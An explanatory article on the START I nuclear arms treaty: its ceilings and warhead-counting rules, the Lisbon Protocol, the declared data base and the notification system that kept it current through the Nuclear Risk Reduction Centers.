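# START I data exchanges, telemetry sharing and unique identifiers

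## What START I limited and who checked it

START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, committed the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their long-range nuclear forces and to let each other verify the cuts. Presidents George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Moscow on 31 July 1991. It entered into force on 5 December 1994, almost three years after the Soviet Union dissolved, with Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine taking its place as parties. The treaty expired in December 2009 after its full fifteen-year term. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I)* (2022), it brought the first significant reduction in both countries' strategic nuclear stockpiles.

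The treaty has nineteen articles, and nine further documents are part of it. One article sets the ceilings. Much of the rest covers how to count weapons, where their owner may keep them, and how the other side can check the count. The negotiators never agreed on a definition of "strategic offensive arms". Instead, they listed the systems they wanted to limit and defined them broadly enough to include modernised replacements, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the official American commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*.

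### The starting point in SALT

The two countries had limited strategic arms before START. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an interim agreement on offensive weapons in 1972, alongside the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on missile defences, and then SALT II in 1979. Yuri Nazarkin, who led the Soviet delegation at the START talks from April 1989, recalls in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* that the US Senate never ratified SALT II. SALT put its ceilings mainly on launchers. The overall limit in SALT II covered heavy bombers, ballistic missiles carried by aircraft, and launchers for land-based and submarine-based missiles, according to the treaty text in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*.

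The SALT agreements relied on national technical means to check compliance. These are a state's own equipment for watching another state from a distance, such as reconnaissance satellites, ships and aircraft that follow missile tests, and ground stations like the American radar on Shemya Island in Alaska. Neither agreement let one side send inspectors to the other's bases. Each side promised not to destroy, blind, jam or otherwise interfere with the other's instruments. START I copied that promise word for word from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Like the agreements of the 1970s, it also banned concealment that impedes such monitoring, but it allowed ordinary cover at missile bases and shelters against the weather.

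Launchers suit this kind of observation. A silo, for example, is large, fixed and slow to build. But satellites cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone or what is inside a sealed container. According to the commentary on the Federation of American Scientists site, satellites and radars cannot distinguish a launch canister holding a real missile from one holding a training dummy. START I limited both warheads and missiles that travel in canisters, so verifying it required information that remote observation could not supply.

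President Reagan outlined the American opening position at Eureka College on 9 May 1982. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The START Proposal* (1982), it would have limited each side to 5,000 warheads on no more than 850 ballistic missiles, with at most 2,500 of the warheads on land-based missiles. A second phase would deal with the missiles' carrying capacity. The proposal would have restricted the Soviet Union more, because its strength was in large land-based missiles, while the United States had the advantage at sea and in the air. The Soviet side left the talks when the United States deployed intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Negotiations resumed in 1985, and the Reykjavik summit of 1986 produced the basic framework of the later treaty. A dispute over missile defence then blocked progress until September 1989, when the Soviet side stopped insisting on a legal link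 between missile defence and strategic arms reductions.

### The weapons and the terms for them

The treaty's definitions are in an annex, the U.S. Department of State's *Terms and Their Definitions*, and several of them determine what counts toward the treaty's limits.

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based ballistic missile with a range above 5,500 kilometres. It may be based in a silo or on a mobile road or rail launcher. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is a ballistic missile with a range above 600 kilometres, of a type that has been carried in or launched from a submarine at least once. A heavy bomber is a bomber that can fly more than 8,000 kilometres or carry long-range nuclear air-launched cruise missiles, which are small pilotless aircraft with a range above 600 kilometres.

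That last figure nearly made the talks fail. The American side wanted the threshold at 1,500 kilometres, then 1,000, then 800, because it was testing a new cruise missile with an 800-kilometre range. The Soviet side refused to go above 600, which Nazarkin ties to the reach of Soviet air defences. The two sides agreed on 600 kilometres in the early morning of 19 May 1990, after Secretary of State James Baker gave an assurance that the new missile would never carry a nuclear warhead.

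A missile is deployed if it is in a deployed launcher, or if the rules treat it as being in one. The rules treat every operational silo and every missile tube on a launched submarine as full, so neither side could lower its total by claiming that some silos were empty. A missile that a crew removes for maintenance still counts as being in its old launcher as long as it remains where the rules allow, which avoids counting it twice.

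Non-deployed missiles are the rest, such as spares in depots and missiles at factories or test ranges. START I limited spare missiles for mobile launchers to 250 but set no overall limit on spares for silos and submarines. This was probably because a hidden mobile launcher and a hidden spare would together make a usable weapon, whereas a spare silo missile needs a silo. A treaty-limited item was any missile, launcher, bomber or other object whose number or location the treaty restricted.

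A reentry vehicle is the shell that carries one warhead back through the atmosphere. Many missiles hold several, and some of these have a dispensing mechanism, the final manoeuvring part of the missile, which aims and releases the vehicles one by one. Throw-weight is the useful weight that a missile can deliver, including its warheads and the device that releases them. For existing missile types, the accountable throw-weight was the greatest demonstrated in flight tests, under the rules in the Federation of American Scientists' *Determination and Accountability of ICBM and SLBM Throw-weight*. Only the Soviet Union had heavy ICBMs, defined as those with a throw-weight above 4,350 kilograms or a launch weight above 106,000 kilograms.

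### The ceilings

Article II of the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty*, the official English text, gives the final limits. The table lists them beside the totals the two sides declared for 1 September 1990.

| What the treaty limited | Final limit for each side | United States, 1990 | Soviet Union, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed delivery vehicles (ICBMs and SLBMs with their launchers, and heavy bombers) | 1,600 | 2,246 | 2,500 |
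| Deployed heavy ICBMs | 154 | none | 308 |
| Attributed warheads, total | 6,000 | 10,563 | 10,271 |
| Attributed warheads on ICBMs and SLBMs | 4,900 | 8,210 | 9,416 |
| Attributed warheads on mobile ICBMs | 1,100 | under the limit | under the limit |
| Attributed warheads on heavy ICBMs | 1,540 | none | 3,080 |
| Throw-weight of deployed missiles, metric tons | 3,600 | 2,361.3 | 6,626.3 |

Both sides had to cut their attributed warheads by a little over 40 per cent. The other limits affected the two sides less evenly. The United States was already well below the throw-weight ceiling, so only the Soviet Union had to reduce its throw-weight, by about 46 per cent. Only the Soviet Union had heavy missiles, and it had to halve that force.

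The parties had seven years to reduce their forces to the treaty's final limits, with interim ceilings of 2,100 delivery vehicles and 9,150 warheads after three years, and 1,900 and 7,950 after five. In an exchange of letters, the Soviet Union agreed to a separate timetable for heavy missiles. It would eliminate at least 22 heavy-missile launchers a year, which would add up to the required 154 over seven years.

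### What an attributed warhead is

The 6,000 warheads in the table are units of account under the treaty, not physical warheads. The Memorandum of Understanding, which holds the declared data base, listed a number of warheads for each existing missile type. Every deployed missile counted as the number listed for its type, regardless of how many warheads it carried.

The Soviet SS-18, the heavy missile in the table, was listed at ten warheads. Each SS-18 counted as ten whether it carried ten reentry vehicles or six, and an empty operational SS-18 silo also counted as ten. The total for 308 missiles was therefore 3,080 warheads.

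This made verification much easier. The United States needed to know how many SS-18 launchers existed, which it could largely learn from satellites, but not exactly how many warheads each missile carried. It only had to be confident that no SS-18 carried more than ten, because the treaty forbade either side to test or deploy a missile with more warheads than its listed number.

A new missile type had no listed warhead number, so it counted as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles with which its owner had flight-tested it. A simulated release of a reentry vehicle counted the same as a real one. An owner could still cheat by testing a large missile with few reentry vehicles and loading more later, so the treaty set a minimum for most designs. This was 40 per cent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on that type, rounded down.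 For a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and a reentry vehicle of 100 kilograms, the formula gives 4.4, so the missile counted as at least four warheads. Modern missiles devote roughly half their throw-weight to reentry vehicles, but the Soviet Union held out for 40 per cent because some of its designs were less efficient. Both rules depended on flight-test results, so the other side had to be able to observe the tests well enough to determine the number.

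Each side could also lower the number of warheads listed for a few existing missile types, by up to 1,250 warheads in total. If a side reduced the number on a missile other than the American Minuteman III by more than two, it had to destroy the platform that held the reentry vehicles and fit a new one, which made it harder to put the warheads back. Any reduction on the Minuteman III required a new platform.

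For bombers, by contrast, the rule undercounted warheads. The first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, though each could carry up to twenty. The first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight each and could carry sixteen. That left room for 1,500 uncounted weapons on the American side and 1,440 on the Soviet side. A bomber that carried only nuclear bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many it held. Nazarkin considers this the biggest concession his side made, given the American lead in bombers. According to the official commentary, real bomber loads would almost certainly exceed the attributed ones. A country at its limit of 6,000 could therefore lawfully have more than 6,000 strategic warheads in service.

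### Four states in place of one

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, before either side had ratified the treaty, leaving its strategic weapons in four countries. The Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance* gives estimates of about 1,900 strategic warheads in Ukraine, 1,410 in Kazakhstan and 100 in Belarus. The rest were in Russia.

On 23 May 1992 the United States and the four successor states signed a protocol in Lisbon that made all of them parties to START I. The U.S. Department of State's *Lisbon Protocol* required the four successors to assume the Soviet obligations together and to arrange among themselves for verification to work "equally and consistently" across their combined territory. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also undertook to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. The treaty's limits and inspection quotas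 did not increase with the number of parties. Where the treaty allowed ten inspections of a given kind each year, the United States could divide those ten among the four states as it liked, according to the protocol analysis on the Federation of American Scientists site.

Ratification took another two and a half years. Russia's parliament refused to complete it until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ukraine's parliament at first offered to dismantle only 36 per cent of the delivery vehicles and 42 per cent of the warheads on its soil. It dropped those limits in February 1994, after Ukraine agreed with the United States and Russia on compensation and security assurances. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 5 December 1994, and the five parties exchanged their instruments of ratification the same day. The last strategic weapons left Kazakhstan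 in April 1995, Ukraine in June 1996 and Belarus in November 1996.

### The working parts

START I kept national technical means and added other sources of information. The Memorandum of Understanding listed each side's forces, their locations and technical characteristics. Notifications in ten categories reported changes, movements, tests and planned activities. The two sides sent them through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed communication offices in the two capitals, and the receiving side had to acknowledge each one within an hour.

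A country testing a missile had to broadcast its telemetry, the measurements made on board, and hand over recordings afterwards. The two sides had quarrelled over encryption of these broadcasts under SALT II, and START I banned it with limited exceptions. Every ICBM of a mobile type carried a unique identifier, a production number that was never repeated.

Twelve types of on-site inspection let each side compare the declarations with the objects themselves, and each side could station monitors permanently at the exits of factories that produced mobile ICBMs. Up to seven times a year, a party could also ask the other to bring mobile launchers or bombers into the open to be counted by satellite. Questions about compliance went to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, whose only members were the parties.

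The parties did all the checking themselves. American inspectors visited bases in the former Soviet Union, inspectors from the successor states visited American bases, and each government compared what it found with its own intelligence and decided for itself whether the other side had complied.

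## The declared data base

The treaty's Memorandum of Understanding contains the lists that each government compared with its own intelligence. They cover the weapons and their locations, the supporting equipment and buildings, and the dimensions by which an inspector could recognise each item. According to the official American commentary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, the two sides exchanged more data than they had under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The lists also cover some sites that the treaty did not open to inspectors.

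### Four sections and ten annexes

The four sections contain totals, and the annexes contain the detail behind them. Section I gives the number of warheads and the throw-weight attributed to each type of missile, and the number of warheads attributed to bombers. Section II gives totals for the forces that count toward the treaty's main ceilings. Section III covers missiles for which a side has reduced the number of attributed warheads, and Section IV gives totals for items under the treaty's other limits, such as test launchers.

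| Annex | Contents |
|---|---|
| A | ICBMs, their launchers, shelters and support equipment, base by base |
| B | SLBMs and their launchers, base by base |
| C | Heavy bombers and former heavy bombers, base by base |
| D | ICBMs and SLBMs at space launch sites |
| E | Eliminated facilities (empty at signature) |
| F | Technical data on missiles, mobile launchers and support equipment |
| G | Technical data and distinguishing features of bombers |
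| H | Technical data on long-range nuclear air-launched cruise missiles |
| I | Other lists, including missiles on museum display, rocket-motor plants, factories under permanent monitoring, and inspectors' points of entry |
| J | Rules for coordinates, site diagrams, photographs and measurements |

A former heavy bomber is one that now serves another purpose, such as refuelling or reconnaissance.

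The Memorandum has three ways of showing that there is no figure. "NONE" means the party has no such item at present. A dash means the category does not apply to that party. A blank means the data do not exist yet but the party will supply them.

### Why the data date from 1 September 1990

The two sides chose this date in late 1990 so that each would have time to study the other's figures before signing. They signed eleven months after the date of the data. While it was still free not to sign, each government could compare the lists with its own satellite photographs and ask about anything that looked wrong.

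The two sides exchanged photographs of their weapons on signing day and site diagrams a month later, on 30 August 1991. The treaty was not yet in force, so they applied the rules for diagrams and photographs provisionally, for twelve months at a time. They also agreed to exhibit missiles, mobile launchers, bombers and cruise missiles to each other before the treaty took effect, so that inspectors could check them against the technical annexes.

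The Memorandum gave figures for an agreed date, 1 September 1990, so some were already out of date when the treaty was signed. For example, it listed one Soviet Yankee II submarine with twelve launchers for the SS-N-17 missile, although the Soviet Union had eliminated them before signing. The treaty entered into force more than four years after the agreed date, and the first complete update was due within 30 days of entry into force. Further updates followed every six months.

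### The forces each side declared

A Federation of American Scientists chart (1991) breaks down the declared forces by type. The totals for each category are as follows.

| Deployed on 1 September 1990 | US delivery vehicles | US attributed warheads | Soviet delivery vehicles | Soviet attributed warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 1,000 | 2,450 | 1,398 | 6,612 |
| SLBMs | 672 | 5,760 | 940 | 2,804 |
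| Heavy bombers | 574 | 2,353 | 162 | 855 |
| Total | 2,246 | 10,563 | 2,500 | 10,271 |

The totals are close, but the composition of the forces differs greatly. About 64 per cent of the Soviet warheads were on land-based missiles, including 4,880 on SS-18s and SS-19s. The United States had more than half of its warheads on submarine-launched missiles. Only the Soviet Union had mobile ICBMs in service: 33 SS-24s on trains and 288 SS-25s on road vehicles. These had 618 attributed warheads, well below the ceiling of 1,100 for mobile ICBMs.

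The Soviet total already included one large reduction. The Memorandum lowered the number of warheads attributed to each of the 224 SS-N-18 missiles on Soviet submarines from seven to three. At seven each, the total would have been 896 higher, at 11,167. Those 896 counted against the allowance of 1,250 for such reductions, leaving 354 for other missile types.

### From one base to the treaty total

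The totals had to follow from the entries for individual bases. Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota is a simple example. It had 150 silos for the Minuteman II missile, according to the National Park Service. Each silo counted as one missile with one warhead, so Ellsworth contributed 150 of each. Its contribution went into the totals in these steps:

1. The other Minuteman II bases had 300 silos, which brought the type to 450 missiles and 450 warheads.
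2. The 500 Minuteman IIIs and 50 Peacekeepers brought all American ICBMs to 1,000 missiles and 2,450 warheads. This is the end of the addition within Annex A.
3. The submarine missiles in Annex B brought the ballistic missiles to 1,672, with 8,210 warheads.
4. The bombers in Annex C brought the total in Section II to 2,246 delivery vehicles and 10,563 warheads.

A change to any entry also had to be carried through to the totals. For example, the twelve SS-N-17s counted as one warhead each, so removing them alone would lower the Soviet totals from 940 to 928 SLBMs, from 2,500 to 2,488 delivery vehicles and from 10,271 to 10,259 attributed warheads.

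The United States declared 189 B-52s equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, with 1,968 warheads. The first 150 counted as ten warheads each, or 1,500 in total. Under Article III of the treaty, in the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (1991), each additional bomber counted as the number of cruise missiles it was actually equipped to carry. The remaining 39 therefore account for 468 warheads, or twelve each. The United States had to identify these additional bombers by type, variant and air base, so the Soviet side could check the number of warheads counted for each one as well as the number of aircraft.

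This structure made some kinds of cheating harder. To understate its total, a government also had to understate the entry for at least one base, which the other side could photograph and usually inspect. But checking the sums could only show whether the lists were consistent with each other, so it would not reveal a missile left out of every list.

### Figures the other side had not accepted

Listing a figure in the Memorandum did not mean that the other side agreed with it, unless the text specifically said so. The official commentary explains that this kept the data open to challenge. Without the rule, a government questioned about one of its figures could have replied that both sides had already agreed to it.

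The main exception was Section I, where the initial warhead and throw-weight values for existing missile types were "agreed" data. Unlike a count of silos, these values were multipliers used to calculate every total. If the United States could later have argued that an SS-18 should count as twelve warheads, or the Soviet Union that it should count as eight, the ceiling of 6,000 would have had no fixed meaning. For the SS-18, the treaty also barred any later change to either value.

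The Soviet Union listed 37 fixed test launchers in Section IV, above the treaty's limit of 25. This was not a violation, since the limit did not apply until the treaty entered into force. Unlike the main ceilings, it applied in full from that day, so the Soviet Union had to destroy twelve launchers beforehand. Every other figure in Section IV was within its limit.

The lists also contained ordinary mistakes. The Memorandum swapped the American names for two variants of the Soviet Bison bomber. Russian inspectors noticed that a Poseidon missile at the Navy Yard museum in Washington was missing from the list of museum displays. It was an inert mock-up that had been there since 1980, and the US State Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995) records a promise to add it at the next update. It was also unclear whether the declared height of the shelters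 for Soviet missile trains was measured to the highest point, and Russia confirmed that it should be.

The parties could correct such errors through the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, without using the treaty's formal amendment procedure, as long as the correction did not affect substantive rights. A US Department of Defense list of the commission's agreements includes one on technical data for the train shelters and another, still confidential, on corrections to coordinates.

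There seems to be no public comparison of the declared Soviet figures with earlier American intelligence estimates. The two were probably close for silos and submarines, which satellites could count, and less close for spare missiles in storage. A little indirect evidence comes from an October 1991 American memo on Gorbachev's announcement that 503 ICBMs would come off alert. The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, obtained the memo from CIA files. The memo compares the announcement with the September 1990 exchange and notes that the 503 included some missiles the Soviet Union had deactivated since then. The analysts evidently found the declared figures good enough to use as a baseline, but this does not show how accurate their own earlier estimates had been.

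### Coordinates, diagrams and photographs

A declared missile base is easier to check if both sides know exactly where it is. The US State Department's *Annex J* therefore required coordinates, but in general only to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude (a minute of latitude is about 1.85 kilometres). The INF Treaty had given some locations to the nearest second, or about 30 metres. Soviet negotiators worried that such precision would have military value, according to the Federation of American Scientists' commentary on Annex J.

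Coordinates in degrees and minutes were usually enough to identify a site. If two similar-looking facilities were within a minute of each other, their owner normally had to give the seconds too, though silos within a group were exempt. If the other side still could not tell two places apart, it could ask the owner, which then had 15 days to explain the difference or provide better coordinates. The two countries used different models of the Earth's surface, but this shifted positions by about 200 metres or less.

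Site diagrams showed, to scale, the layout of each facility that inspectors could visit. Each diagram marked the boundary, the road and rail entrances, and a reference point with coordinates. It had to show the structures that held declared items, and any others large enough to hold such items that the owner intended for them. It could omit a building whose doors were too small for the item to pass through. Very large test ranges and training areas had no diagram, only the coordinates of points along their edges.

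The boundary defined the area of an inspection, so a government could in principle have redrawn it to leave out a building it didn't want inspected. The parties later added a rule that a side wanting to exclude a building had to state what would happen to it, and then agree in the commission on the new boundary and on inspections of the excluded area. The US State Department's *Joint Statement Number S-1* (1996) records one boundary change of this kind, at the Teykovo base for road-mobile missiles.

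The data on missile trains also needed a correction. A request to display trains in the open had to name each parking site by its designation, but the original format of Annex A had no place for designations. The parties agreed to add them in the first update, according to the US State Department's *JCIC Joint Statements*. American officials also asked about railway spurs missing from the diagram of the Bershet' train base. They dropped the question on the understanding that Russia would not keep missiles or their support equipment on the spurs.

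Each photograph had to be in black and white, sharply focused, and at least 18 by 24 centimetres, with the object filling at least 80 per cent of the frame in one direction. A measuring rod with alternating black and white half-metre bands stood beside the object so that the other side could estimate its dimensions. Each side photographed road-mobile launchers both with and without their missiles, and bombers from the front right, carrying the maximum number of nuclear weapons they could hold externally.

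The technical annexes recorded lengths of two metres or more to the nearest ten centimetres and shorter lengths to the nearest centimetre. The length of a missile's first stage had two definitions because the parties used it for two purposes. An inspector identifying a missile needed an outside measurement, such as the distance from the nozzle to the point where the stage separates. To decide whether a modified missile was a new type, the parties measured the solid-fuel motor case or the liquid-fuel tanks, which were hard to lengthen without redesigning the stage.

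### What the Memorandum left out

The Memorandum gave the number of mobile missiles by type and location but not their unique identifiers, which the parties handled under the inspection rules. It also had no entry for conventionally armed long-range cruise missiles on bombers, which the parties reported in separate notifications.

The treaty did not cover nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines. The two governments made separate political declarations about them, with a ceiling of 880 for each side. A warhead tally by the disarmament group PLRC adds 880 such missiles to its totals. The usual explanation for the separate treatment is that verification was difficult because nuclear and conventional versions look much alike, and that the US Navy did not want Soviet inspectors on its ships.

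The Memorandum listed missile submarines under repair at their permanent bases, not at the shipyards where they were, to keep naval shipyards out of the treaty. The American commentary argues that neither side could have protected sensitive equipment in a shipyard during an inspection, and that satellites could generally keep track of submarines anyway. The United States similarly listed the submarines it operated from Holy Loch, Scotland, under a missile facility in Charleston, South Carolina, because it did not regard Holy Loch as a base in the treaty's sense. On the day of signature, Secretary of State Baker promised in a letter to end operations at Holy Loch within five months of the treaty's entry into force.

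The parties treated a few objects individually. Under the treaty's agreed statements, available on the Federation of American Scientists site, the totals left out three Soviet Bison aircraft that had been converted to carry oversized cargo. The United States declared its remaining Minuteman I missiles separately every six months, as a former type. In 1996 it had 26 Minuteman I first stages, which had the same dimensions as those of the Minuteman II and III. Russia insisted that they were Minuteman IIIs. The disagreement had no practical effect, because the treaty did not limit spare missiles of either kind.

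### What the public could see

Article VIII, in the US State Department's *Treaty Articles*, allowed either government to publish all of the 1 September 1990 data and the accompanying photographs. Coordinates and site diagrams stayed confidential at Soviet insistence. They are in a separate agreement, which the United States classified, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The US Senate received copies of the diagrams when it considered the treaty. A later addition to Annex J clarified that the ban on publication applied only to the side that received the information, so a government could still publish its own coordinates.

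The US State Department's *Annex 1 to Notification Protocol* allowed the parties to release later notifications of data after three months. The commentary on the Federation of American Scientists site explains that the routine updates contained no coordinates, which presumably made them easier to publish. Missile test data had stricter protection. The US State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information* barred the receiving side from publishing the tapes or the accompanying data.

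Accounts differ on how much of the data became public. The Federation of American Scientists' *New START Data Exchange* describes the exchanged data as classified, with only aggregate numbers released twice a year. But outside researchers seem to have had detailed figures. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* compares the 1990 declaration with that of January 2000. Podvig (2006), who runs a website on Russian nuclear forces, reported 760 Russian delivery vehicles with up to 3,360 warheads from the exchange for 1 July 2006. A reader then asked why his count of SS-18s at one base, Dombarovsky, had changed from 40 to 46.

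## Notifications that kept the data current

A missile force changes constantly as factories deliver new missiles, crews move them between bases and depots, and test launches use them up. Full updates of the declared data base came only twice a year, so START I also required notifications of individual changes in between. The first full set of data was due by 4 January 1995. Later updates were due within 30 days of the end of each half-year, so the next was due by 30 July.

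The US State Department's *Protocol on Notifications* lists what each message had to contain and when it was due. According to the official American commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*, the messages were meant to help each side prepare for inspections and understand the activities its own satellites and other sensors detected. For example, a satellite photograph might show a missile transporter arriving at a depot, but not where the missile came from or whether it was new. A notification could supply that information. A false report was risky because the sender did not know exactly what the other side had seen.

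### The ten sections

| Section | What it made visible | Example of a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| I | Changes to the declared data, new facilities, planned force levels | Most changes: within 5 days |
| II | Movements of missiles, launchers and bombers | Completed transit of a spare missile: within 48 hours |
| III | Throw-weight | Increase shown in a flight test: within 5 days |
| IV | Conversions and eliminations | Planned elimination: at least 30 days ahead |
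| V | Displays in the open for satellites | Cancellation for reasons beyond the owner's control: within 12 hours of the request |
| VI | Flight tests and telemetry | Complaint about an unreadable tape: within 60 days of receiving it |
| VII | New types of weapon | First prototype missile leaving its factory: at least 48 hours ahead |
| VIII | Corrections and rescheduling | Changed details of a launcher's relocation: at least 12 hours ahead |
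| IX | Inspections and permanent monitoring | Set by the separate inspection rules |
| X | Operational dispersals | Start of a dispersal: within 18 hours |

The parties sent many of these notifications after the event. Each event needed only one notification, even if it changed many entries in the data base. The treaty required advance notice where the other side might need time to prepare. A party had to announce a new facility at least 30 days before it came into use. For a new missile factory, the notice was due at least 90 days before the first missile left, because the other side might want to station monitors at the exits.

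The owner had to report a new silo within five days of starting to dig. The silo began to count toward the limits when the digging and concrete work were finished, or 12 months after the digging began, whichever came first. The other side therefore knew the silo's location well before it could hold a missile.

By 1 February each year, each side also described the forces it planned to have at the end of that year. Bush and Gorbachev had agreed on this exchange at their summit in June 1990. The plan was not binding, but a side that expected to exceed its planned number for any type had to give 30 days' notice.

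An owner could declare a missile type retired once it had eliminated the type's launchers, with exceptions such as those at test ranges. The regular data base then listed only the retired missiles' technical characteristics. The owner had to report how many of the missiles remained and where they were, so the other side could keep track of them. It did this every three months for mobile types and every six months for the rest.

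The owner of a new ICBM had to declare whether it was a mobile type. The declaration was due within five days after the missile was first tested from a mobile launcher, was tested for the eighth time from a fixed launcher, or had its twentieth prototype leave a factory, whichever came first. Mobile missiles brought extra obligations, including identifiers and factory monitoring, so an owner had a reason to delay the declaration. A type declared not to be mobile could never become mobile.

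Plans often slipped, and Section VIII set out when a delay required the owner to send a new notice. Most activities required one if the delay exceeded twice the original notice period, so a notice due 30 days ahead remained valid for a delay of up to 60 days. The rules were stricter for movements, eliminations and conversions. For example, the owner had to announce a launcher's relocation again if it slipped by more than four days.

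### Matching movements to satellite images

The rules for moving a missile depended on whether it was ready for use. A spare missile could travel without advance notice, but its owner had to report the trip within 48 hours after it ended, giving the places and dates of departure and arrival, the means of transport and, for a mobile type, the missile's unique identifier.

Moves of mobile launchers carrying missiles were more urgent to report because these launchers could fire. The owner had to give at least 24 hours' notice before permanently relocating one and confirm its arrival within 48 hours. The move could take no more than 25 days. No more than 15 per cent of deployed road-mobile launchers, or five launchers if that was more, could be away from their normal areas for such moves at once.

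The arrival message also gave the launcher's position, with the date and time, for at least every fourth day it had spent outside its deployment area. The other side could compare these positions with satellite images it had already taken and might detect a false route, though the messages did not let it track the launcher continuously.

Missile trains had a standard configuration, which helped analysts recognise them from above. If a train travelled with a different number of launchers or railcars, the owner reported the dates, the part of the route and the numbers. Trains could also leave their garrisons for routine movements, and the owner gave notice 24 hours before departure and again within 24 hours of return. Only half of a side's rail-mobile launchers could be out on routine movements at any one time, and the other side could use the two notices to check that limit.

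The owner of a bomber had to report a flight only if the aircraft stayed at another listed facility for more than 24 hours. It then had eight more hours to report the visit. The rule exempted most routine flying but covered stays long enough to confuse a count of the aircraft at a base.

When a submarine left a covered building after its missile launchers had been converted, its owner had to report the departure within 24 hours. The rule was there because satellites and other remote sensors might miss the departure, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*.

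### The centers that carried the messages

The two governments already had a channel for such messages. In 1982 Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had proposed centers in Washington and Moscow to manage nuclear crises. A September 1987 agreement created only a secure link for the notifications that other agreements required. The American center began work on 1 April 1988, according to the US State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012).

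The American center belonged to the State Department and the Soviet one to the Ministry of Defence. Diplomats, civil servants and technical staff worked at the Washington center around the clock. They acknowledged each START message within an hour, translated incoming messages into English and passed them to the agencies that needed them. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes a later routine in which staff also tested the line every two hours.

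START messages used numbered formats with fixed contents. By May 2002 there were 153 formats, according to the US State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002). Format 3 reported an ordinary change in data, format 26 a completed missile transit, and format 54 a planned elimination. The receiving side could use format 142 to ask about an unclear message, and the sender could use format 143 to clarify or correct it. Format 144 was for additional messages.

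The same document lists which parts of the notifications a government could publish. Notifications about accidental losses, weapons damaged beyond repair and unique identifiers stayed confidential. A government had to wait three months before publishing data updates or movements of deployed mobile launchers, and the sender could forbid publication of the movements. Neither government could publish the original text of the other's notifications.

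There seems to be no published count of START I messages alone. The US State Department says the treaty caused a "dramatic increase" in traffic but gives no figure. By the end of 1988 the centers had exchanged about 1,800 treaty messages, almost all of them about the INF Treaty. By its tenth anniversary, the American center had sent and received 15,000 notifications under nearly 20 agreements, according to an official quoted by Gottemoeller and Zhukov. The later New START treaty produced roughly 2,000 notifications a year between 2017 and 2022, which suggests the scale of START I traffic but does not measure it.

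From 1994 the centers also carried a separate quarterly exchange that Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin had agreed to. It described each side's current strategic forces and its plans to deactivate or eliminate weapons, supplementing the individual notifications between the half-yearly START updates.

In January 1995 Norwegian scientists warned the Russian Foreign Ministry before launching a research rocket, but the warning never reached the officers operating Russia's early-warning system. The officers detected the launch, and Yeltsin put the strategic forces on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that a notice sent through the Russian center would have reached those officers. This is plausible, since the center was inside the Defence Ministry, but no one knows why the original warning didn't reach them.

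### A stock-and-flow ledger

The notifications let the receiving side work out what the next full update should contain. Suppose that a country declares 300 missiles of one type on 1 January. Over the next six months its factory delivers 12 more, it eliminates 20, it launches four in tests, and it loses one in an accident. The calculation is:

opening stock + production − eliminations − test launches − losses = next declared stock

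With these invented numbers, 300 + 12 − 20 − 4 − 1 = 287. The table shows the same calculation with one launch missing from the messages.

| Entry | All messages received | One launch unreported |
|---|---|---|
| Declared on 1 January | 300 | 300 |
| Produced | +12 | +12 |
| Eliminated | −20 | −20 |
| Launched in tests | −4 | −3 |
| Lost in an accident | −1 | −1 |
| Expected at the next update | 287 | 288 |
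| Declared at the next update | 287 | 287 |
| Unexplained difference | 0 | 1 |

In the last column, one missile is unaccounted for. A clerk may have forgotten to send a notification, or the owner may have hidden the missile. The receiving side could check whether its own radars had recorded a fourth launch. If that did not settle the matter, it could ask for clarification.

If a production message were missing, the receiving side would instead expect 286 missiles and see 287 declared. If the owner failed to report both one launch and one new missile, the errors would cancel out and the expected total would still be 287 (300 + 11 − 20 − 3 − 1). For mobile missiles, the unique identifiers could expose both errors, because one listed identifier would disappear and an unlisted one would appear.

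Each facility also needed its own ledger. If a depot holds 40 of the missiles and a base holds 25, and the owner moves one from the depot to the base without reporting it, the next update lists 39 and 26. The total is still 65, so only comparing each site's count with its ledger reveals the missing notification.

Neither the ledger nor the sums in the Memorandum can reveal a missile that its owner never declares. Finding one requires evidence from outside these records, such as a satellite image, an inspection or a count of missiles leaving the factory.

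### Record-keeping inside the US Air Force

To send accurate notifications, a government had to keep more detailed records than it gave the other side. *Administrative Tools*, part of the US Air Force's START reporting instructions, describes how units entered notifications in a computer system called STARS. The unit's major command reviewed each notification, and a central office approved it before transmission. Units phoned to say a message was coming, and they could send it by fax instead of computer.

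The instructions gave staff little leeway in filling in the forms. Staff had to write "N/A" in any required field that did not apply, give times in Greenwich time, and spell out "Air Force Base" and the state's name. They normally left geographic coordinates blank for the central office to add. This presumably made it less likely that two units would describe the same place differently.

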